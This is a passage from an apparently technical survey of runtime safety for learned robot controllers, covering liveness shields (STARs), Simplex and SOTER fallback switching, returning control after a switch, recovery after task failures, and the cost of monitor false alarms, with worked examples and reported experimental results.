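- A *live group* is a set of moves. If the agent keeps returning to the states where these moves start, it must keep taking at least one of them.

For a task like visiting the charger, the algorithm finds the live groups by working backwards from the goal. The first group contains the moves that lead directly to the charger. The second contains the moves that lead to states where the first group's moves start, and so on. A shield can enforce these local rules by counting, without judging whether an endless run will succeed.

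While the robot operates, the shield counts how often the robot has visited a live group's starting states since it last took one of the group's moves. It also counts how often the robot has taken each co-live move. Before every action, it adjusts the policy's probabilities:

1. It sets the probability of every unsafe move to zero.
2. It adds *γ* times the group's count to each live move, and subtracts *γ* times the move's count from each co-live move.
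3. It replaces negative values with zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It sets any probability at or below a small threshold *θ* to zero and rescales again.

The robot then picks an action at random using the new probabilities. If it takes a live move, that group's count returns to zero. The parameter *γ* determines how quickly a neglected live move becomes more likely, and the threshold *θ* ensures that the move eventually becomes certain instead of just very likely.

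### An example with three states

Suppose a robot can be at the desk, in the corridor or at the charger, and its policy earns a reward for every step the robot spends at the desk. Under this policy, the robot stays at the desk with probability 0.9 and moves to the corridor with probability 0.1. From the corridor, it returns to the desk with probability 0.8 and continues to the charger with probability 0.2. From the charger, it can only go back to the corridor.

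The template has no unsafe or co-live moves. It has two live groups, one with only the move from the corridor to the charger and the other with only the move from the desk to the corridor.

Let *γ* = 0.1 and *θ* = 0.05. When the robot arrives at the desk, the count is zero and the policy's own probabilities apply, 0.9 for staying and 0.1 for leaving. If the robot then stays five times in a row, the shield adds 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 to the value for leaving, which becomes 0.6. After rescaling, the probability of leaving is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4. After ten stays, it is 1.1/2.0 = 0.55. The same happens in the corridor, where the count keeps growing over separate visits until the robot continues to the charger.

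The next table gives the long-run averages for this example.

| *γ* | Steps between charger visits | Share of steps at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shield) | 46 | 87% |
| 0.01 | 30 | 82% |
| 0.1 | 14 | 69% |
| 1 | 6 | 48% |

Even without a shield, the robot keeps returning to the charger, because its policy gives every move some chance of happening. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of any such policy if the robot can reach every state from every other. In such cases, the shield's main practical benefit is more frequent visits.

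### What Anand and colleagues prove

The first theorem states that the shielded policy satisfies the task from every state in the winning region. In the stronger version, the environment is an opponent that chooses every uncertain outcome, and every run satisfies the task. In the weaker version, the outcomes are random, and the run satisfies the task with probability 1.

The difference matters if the door to the charger is sometimes closed. An opponent could keep it closed forever, so the corridor would be outside the winning region and the stronger version would guarantee nothing. If the door has at least a fixed chance of being open at each attempt, the robot will eventually get through with probability 1.

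The second result limits how much the shield interferes. A safety shield can be judged by whether each action it blocks was dangerous, but no single step at the desk is a mistake, so Anand and colleagues compare whole stretches of a run. For any length, say 1,000 steps, and any small number *ε*, there are positive values of *γ* and *θ* for which every sequence of that length that could still lead to success is at most *ε* less likely with the shield than without it. With these values, the shield is so weak that it hardly affects the first 1,000 steps, so keeping interference low delays visits.

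The third result is that the shielded policy's average reward per step can stay as close as desired to the unshielded policy's, so shielding an optimal policy gives an almost optimal one. For tasks like visiting the charger, this requires the whole graph to be in the winning region and to be *strongly connected*, meaning that the robot can get from every state to every other.

The condition ensures that the robot can go to the charger and then return to earning its reward. In the three-state example, a small enough *γ* makes the trips so rare that they hardly affect the average. Suppose instead that the charger is at the bottom of a ramp that the robot can drive down but not up. At the bottom, it can recharge repeatedly, but it will never earn another reward at the desk. Its average reward over an endless run is zero however small *γ* is, because a smaller *γ* only delays the descent.

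A delay is enough if the policy maximises *discounted* reward, in which later rewards count for less. For such policies, Anand and colleagues prove that the shielded reward can stay close to the original even without strong connection.

### The FactoryBot experiments

Anand and colleagues tested the trade-off between progress and reward in FactoryBot, a simulated robot on randomly generated square grids with 5 to 13 cells per side. The robot's policy maximises average reward and ignores a target region that the robot is supposed to keep visiting. The distance between the reward and the target was 0.7 to 0.9 times the grid's width in 189 of the 383 grids, and 0.1 to 0.2 times the width in the other 194. Each run lasted 100,000 steps.

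A higher *γ* led to more frequent visits and a lower reward in both groups. The effect was stronger when the target was far away, since the agent then spends more steps away from the reward on each trip.

At a similar average reward, the robot visited the target much more often with STARs than with a naive method that simply makes the policy's actions more random. The naive method could not raise the frequency of visits above a low level, because the robot reached the target only by wandering around the grid.

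Random wandering is a weak baseline. The closest existing tool for enforcing progress was not publicly available, so the experiment does not show whether STARs is better than other serious methods.

In a second test, Anand and colleagues used Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook together, to see how large a graph the method can handle. The graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield took up to about an hour. This computation is needed only once, before deployment, unless the graph or the task changes.

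### When the graph does not match the machine

All these guarantees concern the graph, and a physical robot may not behave like it. Suppose the graph contains a move from the corridor to the charger, but somebody has locked the door. The shield makes the robot attempt the move, and each attempt resets the count whether or not the robot arrives. The robot will keep trying the door forever without recharging, even though it is following the template.

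If the robot detects that the door is locked, the template can help, because a live group often contains several moves and the task is still achievable if the robot keeps taking any one of them. Anand, Nayak and Schmuck give an example in which one of two such moves becomes unavailable and the agent uses the other without solving the game again. If the locked door is the only way to the charger, no shield can make the robot reach it.

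*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) addresses false assumptions more directly. It writes the task as a conditional promise, such as "if the door keeps opening, the robot keeps visiting the charger". When the environment breaks an assumption, the method revises the specification and weakens the goal only as far as necessary. In tests on a simulated mine pump and an Atari game, the shielded agents complied fully with the specification and earned close to the best possible reward.

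It is difficult to build a faithful graph for machines that move continuously. In an earlier version of *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) explain that safety requires the graph to include everything that could happen to the machine, while progress requires it to include only moves that the machine can really make. They leave building such graphs to future work. *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics* (2024) shows how to build shields from data when the equations of motion are unknown, but its probabilistic guarantees cover only safety.

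A crude graph can be useful even when it provides no guarantee. Anand and colleagues applied STARs to a simulated lunar lander whose state has eight components. For the graph, they used a 60 × 60 grid of positions and assumed that each thruster command moves the lander exactly one cell. The learned policy could land safely, but not necessarily on the landing pad. They ran 200 simulations with each kind of shield.

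| Shield | Landings on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield prevented the lander from leaving the area or landing beside the pad, but did not steer it towards the pad. Adding that steering nearly tripled the success rate. 13% of runs still failed, although the shield would have guaranteed success if the lander had moved as the graph assumed.

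### Adding a deadline instead

Even on a perfect graph, progress that is guaranteed to happen eventually can come too late. Anand and colleagues prove that the count for a live group never exceeds (1/*θ* − 1)/*γ*, as long as this value is at least 1. With *γ* = 0.1 and *θ* = 0.05, the limit is 190 neglected visits, and the probabilities in the three-state example lower it to 170 at the desk and 150 in the corridor. In the worst case, the robot turns back from the corridor 150 times and spends 171 steps at the desk after each, for a total of nearly 26,000 steps between two charger visits. If each step takes 10 seconds, the average time between visits is just over two minutes, but the longest is about three days.

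Such a long gap is extremely unlikely, but a designer who needs certainty would have to plan for three days without charging. Raising *γ* to 1 reduces the worst case to about 48 minutes, but the robot then spends less than half its time at the desk.

A simpler remedy is to require the robot to visit the charger at least every 20 steps. This is a bounded liveness property, so an ordinary safety shield can enforce it if its graph includes a clock. The shield lets the robot stay at the desk until it has just enough time left to reach the charger, then allows only moves that take it there. A policy that always prefers the desk would spend 17 of every 20 steps there, or 85%, and still reach the charger on time.

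The clock makes the graph larger. A four-hour limit in 10-second steps needs 1,440 clock values, which would expand the largest Overcooked graph to about 3.2 billion states. That may still be feasible, since Könighofer and colleagues report that the best current methods can compute safety shields for environments with billions of states.

A deadline also has to be achievable in the worst case. If the door to the charger opens at random, the robot may wait longer than any limit the designer sets, so the shield cannot guarantee a visit within four hours. It can guarantee only that the robot will eventually reach the charger with probability 1, or within four hours with some lower probability that depends on how often the door opens.

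For the charger, though, the battery already sets a deadline. Anand and colleagues suggest raising *γ* when the charge is low, which makes a visit more likely but doesn't guarantee the robot will arrive before the battery runs out. A rule that reserves enough energy for the trip can guarantee a timely arrival if the route is open. STARs is better suited to tasks in which no single delay does much harm, such as occasionally checking a rarely used corridor. The designer can add such a task while the robot is in service by combining the task's template with the existing one, without retraining the policy.

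## Returning control to the learned policy

After a Simplex switch, the backup controller stays in charge until another rule returns control to the complex controller, and the early Simplex systems had no such rule. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that those systems disabled the complex controller after a single command that would have taken the machine out of the recoverable set. It stayed off until a person switched it on again.

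This suited Seto and colleagues' purpose, which was upgrading control software while it was running. A new program that sent a dangerous command probably had a bug and would send the same command again in the same situation. The old program could do the whole job until somebody fixed the new one.

A learned policy may work in almost every state and fail in a few, and its backup often does much less than the whole job. If the delivery robot brakes for a passer-by and the backup never gives up control, the robot will stay stopped in the corridor after the person has gone.

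Returning control to the learned policy is safe only if the switching rule can still catch the policy's next mistake. For the return to be useful, the policy must then keep control long enough to make progress.

### SOTER's inner set

SOTER returns control only when the machine is in its inner set, from which no commands can take it out of the safe set within 2*Δ* seconds. To ensure this happens, Desai and colleagues require the backup to bring the machine into the inner set from every safe state within some finite time and keep it there for at least *Δ* seconds. The decision logic checks the machine's state only once every *Δ* seconds, so it could miss a shorter visit.

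A backup that only brakes can fail this requirement. Let the *spare distance* be the gap that would remain in front of the wall if the warehouse robot braked now. By the earlier formula for the switching distance, with *Δ* = 0.1 s, the policy may act at speed *v* only if the spare distance is at least 0.03 + 0.3*v* metres. In the worst case described earlier, the robot stopped 1 cm from the wall. The required spare distance is 3 cm even at rest, so the policy would never regain control unless the backup could also reverse a little.

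### How a gap prevents rapid alternation

SOTER's conditions guarantee that the policy keeps control for at least one period after each return. With *Δ* = 0.1 s, the controllers can still alternate several times a second. In their drone tests, Desai and colleagues used the largest inner set that the conditions allow, so the policy lost and regained control at the same boundary.

Suppose the warehouse robot's policy keeps accelerating towards the wall. The backup starts braking at 2 m/s with 0.24 m to spare. Braking leaves the spare distance unchanged but lowers the spare distance required, which depends on speed. At 0.6 m/s the robot needs only 0.21 m, so the policy regains control. A tenth of a second later, the robot is moving at 0.7 m/s with 0.14 m to spare and needs 0.24 m, so the backup takes over again. The robot jerks towards the wall, changing controllers every one or two tenths of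 a second.

A gap between the two boundaries prevents this. If the policy regains control only when the robot is at rest at least 1 m from the wall, it keeps control for about a second even if it accelerates straight at the wall again. The backup has to reverse at 0.5 m/s for about 1.5 seconds to create that space. With a distance of 3 m, the policy keeps control for about 1.9 seconds, but the backup has to reverse for 5.5 seconds. Most of that reversing wastes time if the policy would not have repeated its mistake.

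The battery module on Desai and colleagues' drone has a very wide gap between the charge at which the backup takes over and the charge at which the policy regains control. The backup lands the drone when the charge is barely enough for a landing, and the policy regains control only above 85%. If the policy regained control one percentage point above the landing threshold, the drone would take off and have to land again almost immediately. Desai and colleagues leave the programmer to choose the inner set and *Δ*. A longer *Δ* moves both boundaries away from the obstacles, so the backup is in control over more of the space.

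Another way to prevent alternation is a *dwell time*, a minimum period for which the backup must keep control. The parcel robot in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* has a dwell time of 12.45 seconds, the longest recovery time in a large set of simulations. The backup keeps control for this long after every switch, even if the robot is back on its path after two seconds. At the backup's top speed of 0.5 m/s, the robot covers about 6 m in that time, most of a 7.5 m side of the test track. The developers give the long dwell time as one reason for the robot's low average speed.

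Their later design, in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, replaces the timer with a test of the robot's state. The policy regains control when a Lyapunov function *V* falls below a fraction *α* of its value at the edge of a proven stable region. With *α* = 0.25, the robot's deviation must be less than half what it would be at the edge in the same direction. The design also has several backup controllers, and during a recovery the robot may switch only to one with a shorter worst-case recovery time, so it cannot cycle among them. The learned policy has no such limit, because nobody has proved that *V* falls while that policy is in control.

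### Predicting what the policy will do

SOTER's inner set accounts for every command the policy could send. The Neural Simplex Architecture can use a less cautious test because its decision logic can run the policy's neural network in simulation. The logic predicts the next *T* steps under the policy and returns control only if no switch would occur in that time. The usual check still applies to every command after the return, so a poor prediction about the policy leads to another switch rather than an accident.

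For a simulated rover, Phan and colleagues use a simpler test based on distance. The rover moves at up to 0.8 m/s and can stop within 0.2 m. It must stay 0.2 m from obstacles, and another 0.01 m allows for blind spots between its sensors. At top speed, the backup therefore takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle within 0.41 m. The policy regains control only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. At top speed, the rover takes five steps of 0.1 seconds to cover the extra 0.4 m, so the backup cannot take over again in the next four steps.

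The gap also determines where the rover can return to its learned policy after a switch. The rover is 0.2 m wide, so in a corridor narrower than about 1.8 m it can never be at least 0.81 m from both walls. If the backup takes over there, it keeps control until the rover leaves the corridor.

### Retraining the policy after a switch

A return rule does not change the policy, so the robot may make the same mistake at the same place tomorrow. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the policy while the backup is in control. At each step:

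1. The policy proposes an action, which the machine does not carry out.
2. A simulation predicts the state that the action would have led to.
3. The action receives a reward. For the rover, this is −20,000 if the action would have triggered a switch and +10,000 if it would have reached the target. Otherwise, it is a penalty that grows with the distance to the target.
4. The learning algorithm updates the network.

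Phan and colleagues do not train the policy on the backup's actions, because the policy might become just as slow and cautious. Correcting a policy's mistakes during training without penalising them can also leave it unable to avoid them without the backup. On a simulated inverted pendulum, Phan and colleagues trained some policies by replacing every unrecoverable action with the backup's action, and others by penalising such actions. They then ran each policy from 1,000 random starting states. The policies trained with replacements proposed an unrecoverable action in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

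In the main rover experiment, the system made 10,000 runs through a field of 12 obstacles. The backup took over in 456 runs and controlled the rover for 70,974 steps, which produced as many updates. Phan and colleagues then tested four versions of the policy without the backup, each from the same 1,000 starting positions.

| Updates after initial training | Would have triggered a switch | Ran out of time | Reached the target |
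|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the initial training instead was much less effective. After 3 million more steps, the policy would still have triggered a switch in 78 runs. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining's focus on states near the switching boundary. However, the obstacles stayed in the same places throughout training and testing, so the table measures improvement in only one environment.

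The second experiment simulates an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin lowers blood glucose dangerously, and the device cannot take insulin back, so the backup can only turn off the pump and must do so before the excess dose. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the policy. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Without the backup, the original policy reached an unrecoverable state from all 1,000 starting states tested, and the retrained policy did so from none of them.

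The paper reports only 61 updates for this experiment, although each of the 250 runs with a switch should have produced at least one. The experiment also used a simple linear model of the patient, and the controller could observe the patient's full state.

Both experiments date from 2019 and used simulations. The rover's network had two hidden layers of 64 units, so updating it at every step took little compute. Some current robot policies have hundreds of millions of parameters, and updating one of those on board ten times a second would take far more.

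### Why a retrained policy needs new tests

After 20,000 updates, the rover's policy would have triggered about a fifth fewer switches, but it ran out of time more often. It reached the target in 872 runs, up from 865, so its success rate barely changed. An operator who counted only switches would have overestimated the improvement.

An estimated success rate applies only to the version of the policy it was measured on. Retraining changes weights that the network uses in many states, including those where the old version never failed. A thousand successful deliveries by the old version therefore cannot establish that the new one meets its contract.

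Retraining can also change the other rates in the calculation for a chain of subtasks. Engineers calibrated the monitor on the old policy's successful runs, so its false-alarm rate may no longer hold. The new policy may also fail in different places, where the monitor and the backup have different success rates than before. Retraining does not affect SOTER's safety proof or a success guarantee that depends only on the backup.

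If the network changes at every step, no version lasts long enough for a proper test. It is better to retrain a copy while the robot continues to use the old version, then test the copy before installing it. If the copy succeeds in all 59 of 59 independent trials, the operator can be 95% confident that its average success rate under the test conditions is at least 0.95.

Passing the test is weaker evidence when the operator has tested several versions. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. A stricter test for each new version would reduce this risk.

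### When no planned subtask can start

Suppose the delivery robot drops its parcel halfway to the desk, 50 seconds into the drive. The backup stops the robot, and no obstacle is nearby, so SOTER's rule would return control immediately. But the policy has no subtask it can start. The drive's contract requires the robot to start within 0.5 m of the shelf with the parcel in its gripper. The pick-up policy was trained only on parcels on the shelf, and the hand-over starts at the desk.

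Kim and colleagues call this side of the problem *procedural safety*, which includes following the task order, meeting its preconditions and staying in recoverable states. The robot can continue its task only if its state is in the entry set of a subtask that leads towards the goal and enough time remains. If no planned subtask qualifies, the robot has four options.

It can *retry* the subtask. This makes sense if the attempt failed by chance and the entry conditions still hold, as when the gripper slips but the parcel stays on the shelf. Retrying the drive after the drop doesn't help, because the robot would reach the desk with an empty gripper.

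It can *restore the precondition* with a recovery skill that can start from the current state and end in the entry set of a planned subtask. Suppose the robot has a tested 15-second skill for picking parcels up from the floor. Using it restores only part of the precondition, because the robot is still 20 m from the shelf. Under the original contract, the robot would have to drive back and start again. If engineers had also tested the driving policy from positions along the corridor, they could have written a wider entry set, and the robot could continue from where it is.

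It can *choose another route through the task plan*. If the parcel contains printer paper, the robot could fetch an identical one from the shelf. The new plan also has to deal with the dropped parcel, because somebody could trip over it if it were left in the corridor.

Finally, it can *accept a weaker task*. The robot might push the parcel against the wall and tell the recipient where it is. This breaks the original contract but can satisfy another one, such as "the parcel is out of the way and the recipient knows where to find it".

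The next table assumes that the robot drives at 0.4 m/s and takes 20 seconds to pick up a parcel from the shelf. Times count from the start of the original drive, which has a limit of 120 seconds.

| Response to the dropped parcel | Arrival at the desk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retry the drive | 100 s | No parcel |
| Pick up the parcel, return to the shelf and start again | 215 s | Parcel arrives late |
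| Pick up the parcel and continue, with a wider entry set | 115 s | Parcel arrives on time |
| Fetch an identical parcel | 220 s | Replacement arrives late |
| Move the parcel aside and notify the recipient | None | Only the weaker contract is met |

Only one response meets the original deadline, and it requires engineers to prepare a recovery skill and an entry set before the robot drops anything.

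### RoboBRIDGE's four levels of recovery

Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOBRIDGE*, automate part of this choice for robot arms. About five times a second, a small model checks whether the current action is succeeding. If it is confident that the action has failed, the robot stops, and a larger model diagnoses the cause and selects one of four responses:

- *Retry* repeats the current basic movement, such as closing the gripper.
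- *Regenerate* computes a new path for the movement but keeps the plan and the recorded object positions.
- *Replan* makes new movements from the latest object positions.
- *Re-perceive* examines the whole scene again before replanning, in case the recorded positions are wrong.

The levels are ordered by how much the system has to recompute, and none of them weakens the task. For the dropped parcel, the first two would continue the drive without the parcel. Replanning could help if the cameras have located it on the floor, and re-perceiving could help if it has rolled out of view. However, RoboBRIDGE's replanning keeps the order of the main actions, such as picking and then placing, and updates only the current and later ones. The delivery robot has already finished picking, so it would need a planner that can go back a step.

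Yoon and colleagues tested the system with three pretrained policies on 24 simulated kitchen tasks. The average success rate rose from 3.7% to 7.5%. For one policy, they also tested the system with and without its monitor, leaving out the eight tasks that involved moving an object from one place to another. The policy succeeded in 6.2% of runs alone, 6.6% with the planner, and 14.7% with both the planner and the monitor. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from detecting failures and recovering from them.

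The quality of the diagnosis mattered. The 14.7% result used Claude Opus 4.6 for planning and diagnosis. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate was 6.3% with or without the monitor.

Choosing the right recovery level achieves little if the policy cannot carry out the recovery. The eight excluded tasks are the most similar to recovering a dropped parcel, and in the main comparison none of the three policies completed any of them with RoboBRIDGE. More thorough training helped somewhat. On one of these tasks, a fully retrained policy succeeded in 5.9% of runs on its own and 17.6% with RoboBRIDGE.

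### Limiting the number of recoveries

Trying the quickest response first can be worthwhile if a failed attempt does no harm. Suppose the floor pick-up succeeds 85% of the time, and the shelf pick-up and the drive each succeed 95% of the time. Picking up the dropped parcel and driving on works with probability 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81. If the robot fetches a replacement from the shelf whenever the floor pick-up fails, the probability of delivery rises to about 0.94, assuming that the drive back to the shelf always works.

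But a failed attempt can do harm, such as tearing the box or pushing it under a cabinet. Yoon and colleagues report that such irreversible changes were one of the two main causes of the remaining failures, because further retries could not succeed. They call for rules for recognising a hopeless situation and stopping.

Recovery can also repeat endlessly even when each attempt succeeds. If the parcel has a loose lid, the robot may pick it up, drive 2 m, drop it and pick it up again, with every subtask starting from a permitted state. This is the same problem as two controllers alternating in front of a wall, but at the task level, and the remedy is again a limit. The designer can allow two recoveries per delivery, or permit another only if enough time remains to finish the delivery afterwards.

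Once the limit is reached, the robot can only attempt a weaker task. Georgescu and colleagues' shields weaken a goal no further than a broken assumption requires, but the smallest change to a formula is not always best for the recipient. Printer paper can arrive an hour late. If the robot is carrying urgent medicine, though, it may be better to call a person at once. So before the robot enters service, its designer and the people who depend on its deliveries should agree which weaker tasks are acceptable.

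## What fallbacks cost in performance

A backup controller can protect people and still make the parcel late. A fallback can cost performance in four ways:

- The backup controller works more slowly than the learned policy. The delivery robot's backup, for example, drives at 0.3 m/s instead of 0.4 m/s.
- The switching rule acts early because it allows for the worst command the policy could send, even if the policy would never send it.
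- The monitor raises false alarms, which interrupt runs that would have succeeded.
- The monitor and the switching rule need computing time, which can limit how often they run. Longer intervals between checks then force earlier switches.

Measuring these performance losses separately is useful because they have different remedies. A faster backup controller won't help much if false alarms cause most of the lost time.

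### Flight times and utilisation in SOTER

Desai and colleagues timed their drone on a course through four points. With the unverified controller alone, the drone took 10 seconds on average, but it could hit obstacles. With the backup controller alone, it took 24 seconds. The complete system, which uses both controllers, took 14 seconds, so adding the backup increased the flight time by 40%.

In the 104 hours of simulated patrols, however, the unverified controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and Desai and colleagues conclude that ensuring safety did not reduce overall performance. This result looks inconsistent with the 14-second course time. If each controller kept its own average pace, a drone that spent 4% of its time under the backup would finish the course in about 10.2 seconds. For the drone to take 14 seconds, the backup would have to be in charge for about half the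 flight.

The figures probably differ because they come from different kinds of flights. The short course had sharp turns, where the unverified controller tends to overshoot, while the patrols flew between random points in a city. A utilisation figure therefore applies only to missions like those it was measured on.

Even a single mission can lose a lot of time despite high utilisation, because utilisation measures the share of time the learned policy is in control, not progress on the task. Suppose a false alarm stops the delivery robot halfway to the desk, and the backup returns control after 4 seconds. If the contract allows the drive to start only at the shelf, the learned policy has to drive 20 m back and then repeat the 40 m drive. The delivery takes 204 seconds instead of 100, but utilisation is 98%.

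The number of interventions is no better a measure. In Tsai and Hariri's driving simulations, the monitor that checked only the current state triggered the fallback about 30 times per run, while the far more successful predictive monitor triggered it about 5 times. Time or cost per completed task is more informative than either because it includes restarts and repeated work.

### Replaying failures from saved states

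Whether an alarm is worth acting on depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe on a real robot. In a simulator, researchers can go back to the moment of the alarm and try something else. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, did this with two vision-language-action models on simulated tabletop tasks. They recorded 1,562 ordinary runs, 262 of which failed, and restarted runs from saved states 128,340 times. The procedure has four steps:

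1. Run the policy as usual and save the complete state of the simulator and the policy every 8 or 10 steps.
2. Go back to a saved state and let the policy continue, several times, with small random disturbances to the arm's movements.
3. Go back to the same state and run a scripted recovery instead. The arm freezes, lowers and releases any object it seems to be holding, pulls back, and returns control to the policy.
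4. Repeat this for the other saved states, and find the latest one from which the robot can still succeed.

A state counts as recoverable if at least one available option has a success probability of at least 0.5 by a cautious estimate. A run's *recoverability horizon* is its last recoverable state. Every restart keeps the original deadline of 220 steps, so a recovery that starts at step 100 has 120 steps left.

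In the main test, the policy OpenVLA-OFT failed in 66 of 481 runs. A failure was recoverable if at least one saved state gave an available option an even or better chance of success. Letting the policy continue made 14 of the failures recoverable, and adding the scripted recovery as a second option raised that to 34. The other 32 were not recoverable with either option.

The recoverable set of a Simplex system depends on the backup controller in the same way. Engineers can prove a recoverable set for braking, while Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues estimate theirs by trial. In 8 of 20 failures that they examined more closely, the scripted recovery's estimated chance of success was higher at some later states than at earlier ones, so intervening immediately is not always best.

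The same script can also make recovery less likely. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues weakened the policy by adding noise to its movements, 51 of 87 failures had a recoverable state if the policy continued, but only 41 did if the script ran first.

Existing monitors often raise the alarm too late to use these opportunities. Among the 34 recoverable failures, the median horizon was step 64. A monitor that counted steps since the arm's last noticeable movement raised its alarms in failing runs at step 133 on average. An alarm at a random time would also usually come too late, because the horizon is so early.

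### The break-even false-alarm rate

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the run, reset the scene and start again. If the run was going to fail, it needed a reset anyway, so the alarm saves only the remaining steps. If the run was going to succeed, the alarm adds a reset and a new attempt. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the false-alarm rate at which the savings and the losses balance. In the notation used earlier for chains of subtasks, it is

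*f*₀ = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *dcS*/(1 − *cN* + *C*)

All costs are in units of one reset, and the symbols mean:

- *f*₀: the break-even false-alarm rate, as a share of otherwise successful runs;
- *p*: the share of runs that succeed if nobody intervenes;
- *d*: the share of failing runs that trigger an alarm;
- *c*: the cost of one step;
- *S*: the average number of steps saved by stopping a failing run early;
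- *N*: the average number of steps that a falsely stopped run still needed;
- *C*: the expected cost of completing a task, including any retries, if nobody ever intervenes.

The numerator *dcS* is the average saving per failing run. The denominator is the number of steps one false alarm adds, which is the steps for the reset and the new attempt minus the steps the interrupted run no longer uses.

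For OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that counts steps without movement, *p* = 0.863, *d* = 0.879, *S* = 87, *N* = 54 and *C* = 0.297. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues treat one reset as equivalent to ten typical successful runs. Such a run takes 97 steps, so *c* is 0.1/97 ≈ 0.00103.

Out of 1,000 runs, about 137 fail, and the monitor stops 121 of them early, which saves 121 × 87 × 0.00103 ≈ 10.8 resets. Each false alarm adds 1 − 0.056 + 0.297 ≈ 1.24 resets, so the monitor breaks even at about 8.7 false alarms, or 1.0% of the 863 successful runs. Its actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, or about 63 false alarms, which add about 78 resets.

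Engineers had set the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate on separate validation runs. That rate would have been too high even if it had held. A detector that recognised every failing run at its first step would still need a false-alarm rate of no more than 2.8% to 3.3% with this policy, and 2.0% to 2.4% with the other policy, π0.5.

Good scores on the usual measures of detection quality do not establish that acting on a monitor's alarms will help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared 15 combinations of a monitor and a test set, using five measures of accuracy and timing. The monitors passed in 61 of the 75 comparisons, but the researchers could not show for any combination that acting on the alarms was better than ignoring them.

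### When stopping early pays off

The result depends on failures being rare. The next table repeats the calculation for other failure rates. The other inputs stay the same except *C*, which rises with the failure rate because more tasks need retries.

| Share of runs that fail | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2% |
| 14%, as in the test | 1.0% |
| 34% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 3.5% |

A monitor must therefore be extremely precise to help a policy that almost always works, while a mediocre one can help a poor policy. In one test with a weakened policy that failed in 34% of runs, a detector modelled on SAFE did save 0.043 resets per completed task.

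The result also depends on ignoring damage. All 262 failures were timeouts, in which the arm ran out of steps. A real robot might break a cup or jam its gripper during those steps. Suppose stopping a failing run also prevented damage equivalent to *m* resets. In the worked case, the monitor would break even at its actual false-alarm rate of 7.25% if *m* were about 0.6. For a fallback that protects people, *m* is so large that a false-alarm rate of 7% could be acceptable.

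The assumed penalty for a reset matters less. If that penalty is equivalent to only two successful runs, the monitor still adds 0.055 resets per completed task, compared with 0.084 in the original calculation.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues found that responding to alarms with the gentler scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the extra cost by a factor of between 3 and 13. In the main tests, this still showed no benefit over never intervening. When they set each alarm threshold to minimise cost on the validation runs, the chosen threshold produced no alarms in the final test in five of eight cases.

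### Learning when to switch

A switching rule can waste time even when it works as intended and the monitor raises no false alarms. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) proves with a three-state example that a rule based on the recoverable set can forbid harmless actions. The same could happen to a robot that has to cross a forklift lane. Its learned policy always gets across safely, but its backup controller can only brake, so if the backup took over in the middle of the lane, a forklift would hit the robot. The middle of the lane is therefore outside the recoverable set, and the rule never lets the robot enter it.

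Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to find a less cautious rule for choosing between the two controllers at each step. The rule earns a reward of 1 each time it chooses the untrusted controller. Reaching an unsafe state brings a penalty of *r*/(*γⁿ*(1 − *γ*)), where *r* is the largest reward for one step, *n* is the number of states and *γ* is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less.

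In the experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced *n* with the maximum number of steps in a run. With *r* = 1, *γ* = 0.995 and *n* = 400, the penalty is about 1,485. A run could earn at most 1/(1 − 0.995) = 200, by using the untrusted controller forever. The discounted penalty is still slightly more than 200 just before step 400, so any run with a violation has a negative total. The best possible rule must therefore be safe if its total is zero or more.

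Miller and colleagues compared their learned rule with one that uses reachability analysis. In each scenario, vehicles or aircraft had to follow a leader without colliding. The utilisation figures are averages over 100 random variations, and the decision times come from one variation of each scenario.

| Scenario | Utilisation, learned rule | Utilisation, reachability rule | Decision time, learned rule | Decision time, reachability rule |
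|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 65% | 20% | 3.6 ms | 4.9 ms |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 57% | 7% | 3.3 ms | 40 ms |
| The same with an obstacle | 53% | 78% | 3.4 ms | 97 ms |
| Aircraft near ground and buildings | 89% | 48% | 3.8 ms | 193 ms |
| Four followers with an obstacle | 47% | 54% | 6.2 ms | 876 ms |

The learned rule used the untrusted controller much more in three scenarios and less in the other two. Miller and colleagues attribute the weaker results to imperfect training. Neither rule caused a violation in the 100 variations.

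Higher utilisation did not always mean better driving. In the cruise-control scenario, Miller and colleagues also trained a rule that was rewarded for keeping the right position behind the leader. It used the untrusted controller only 6% of the time, but its average distance from the leader was almost the same, at 11.6 compared with 12.3.

The learned rule also gives up the main advantage of Simplex, which is that engineers verify the decision logic. The proof covers the best possible rule, but training may find a worse one, so Miller and colleagues chose among the versions that had been safe in tests. The rule also depends on the untrusted controller behaving as it did in training. If an update makes the robot's policy hesitate in the forklift lane, a rule trained with the old version may let the robot enter and get hit.

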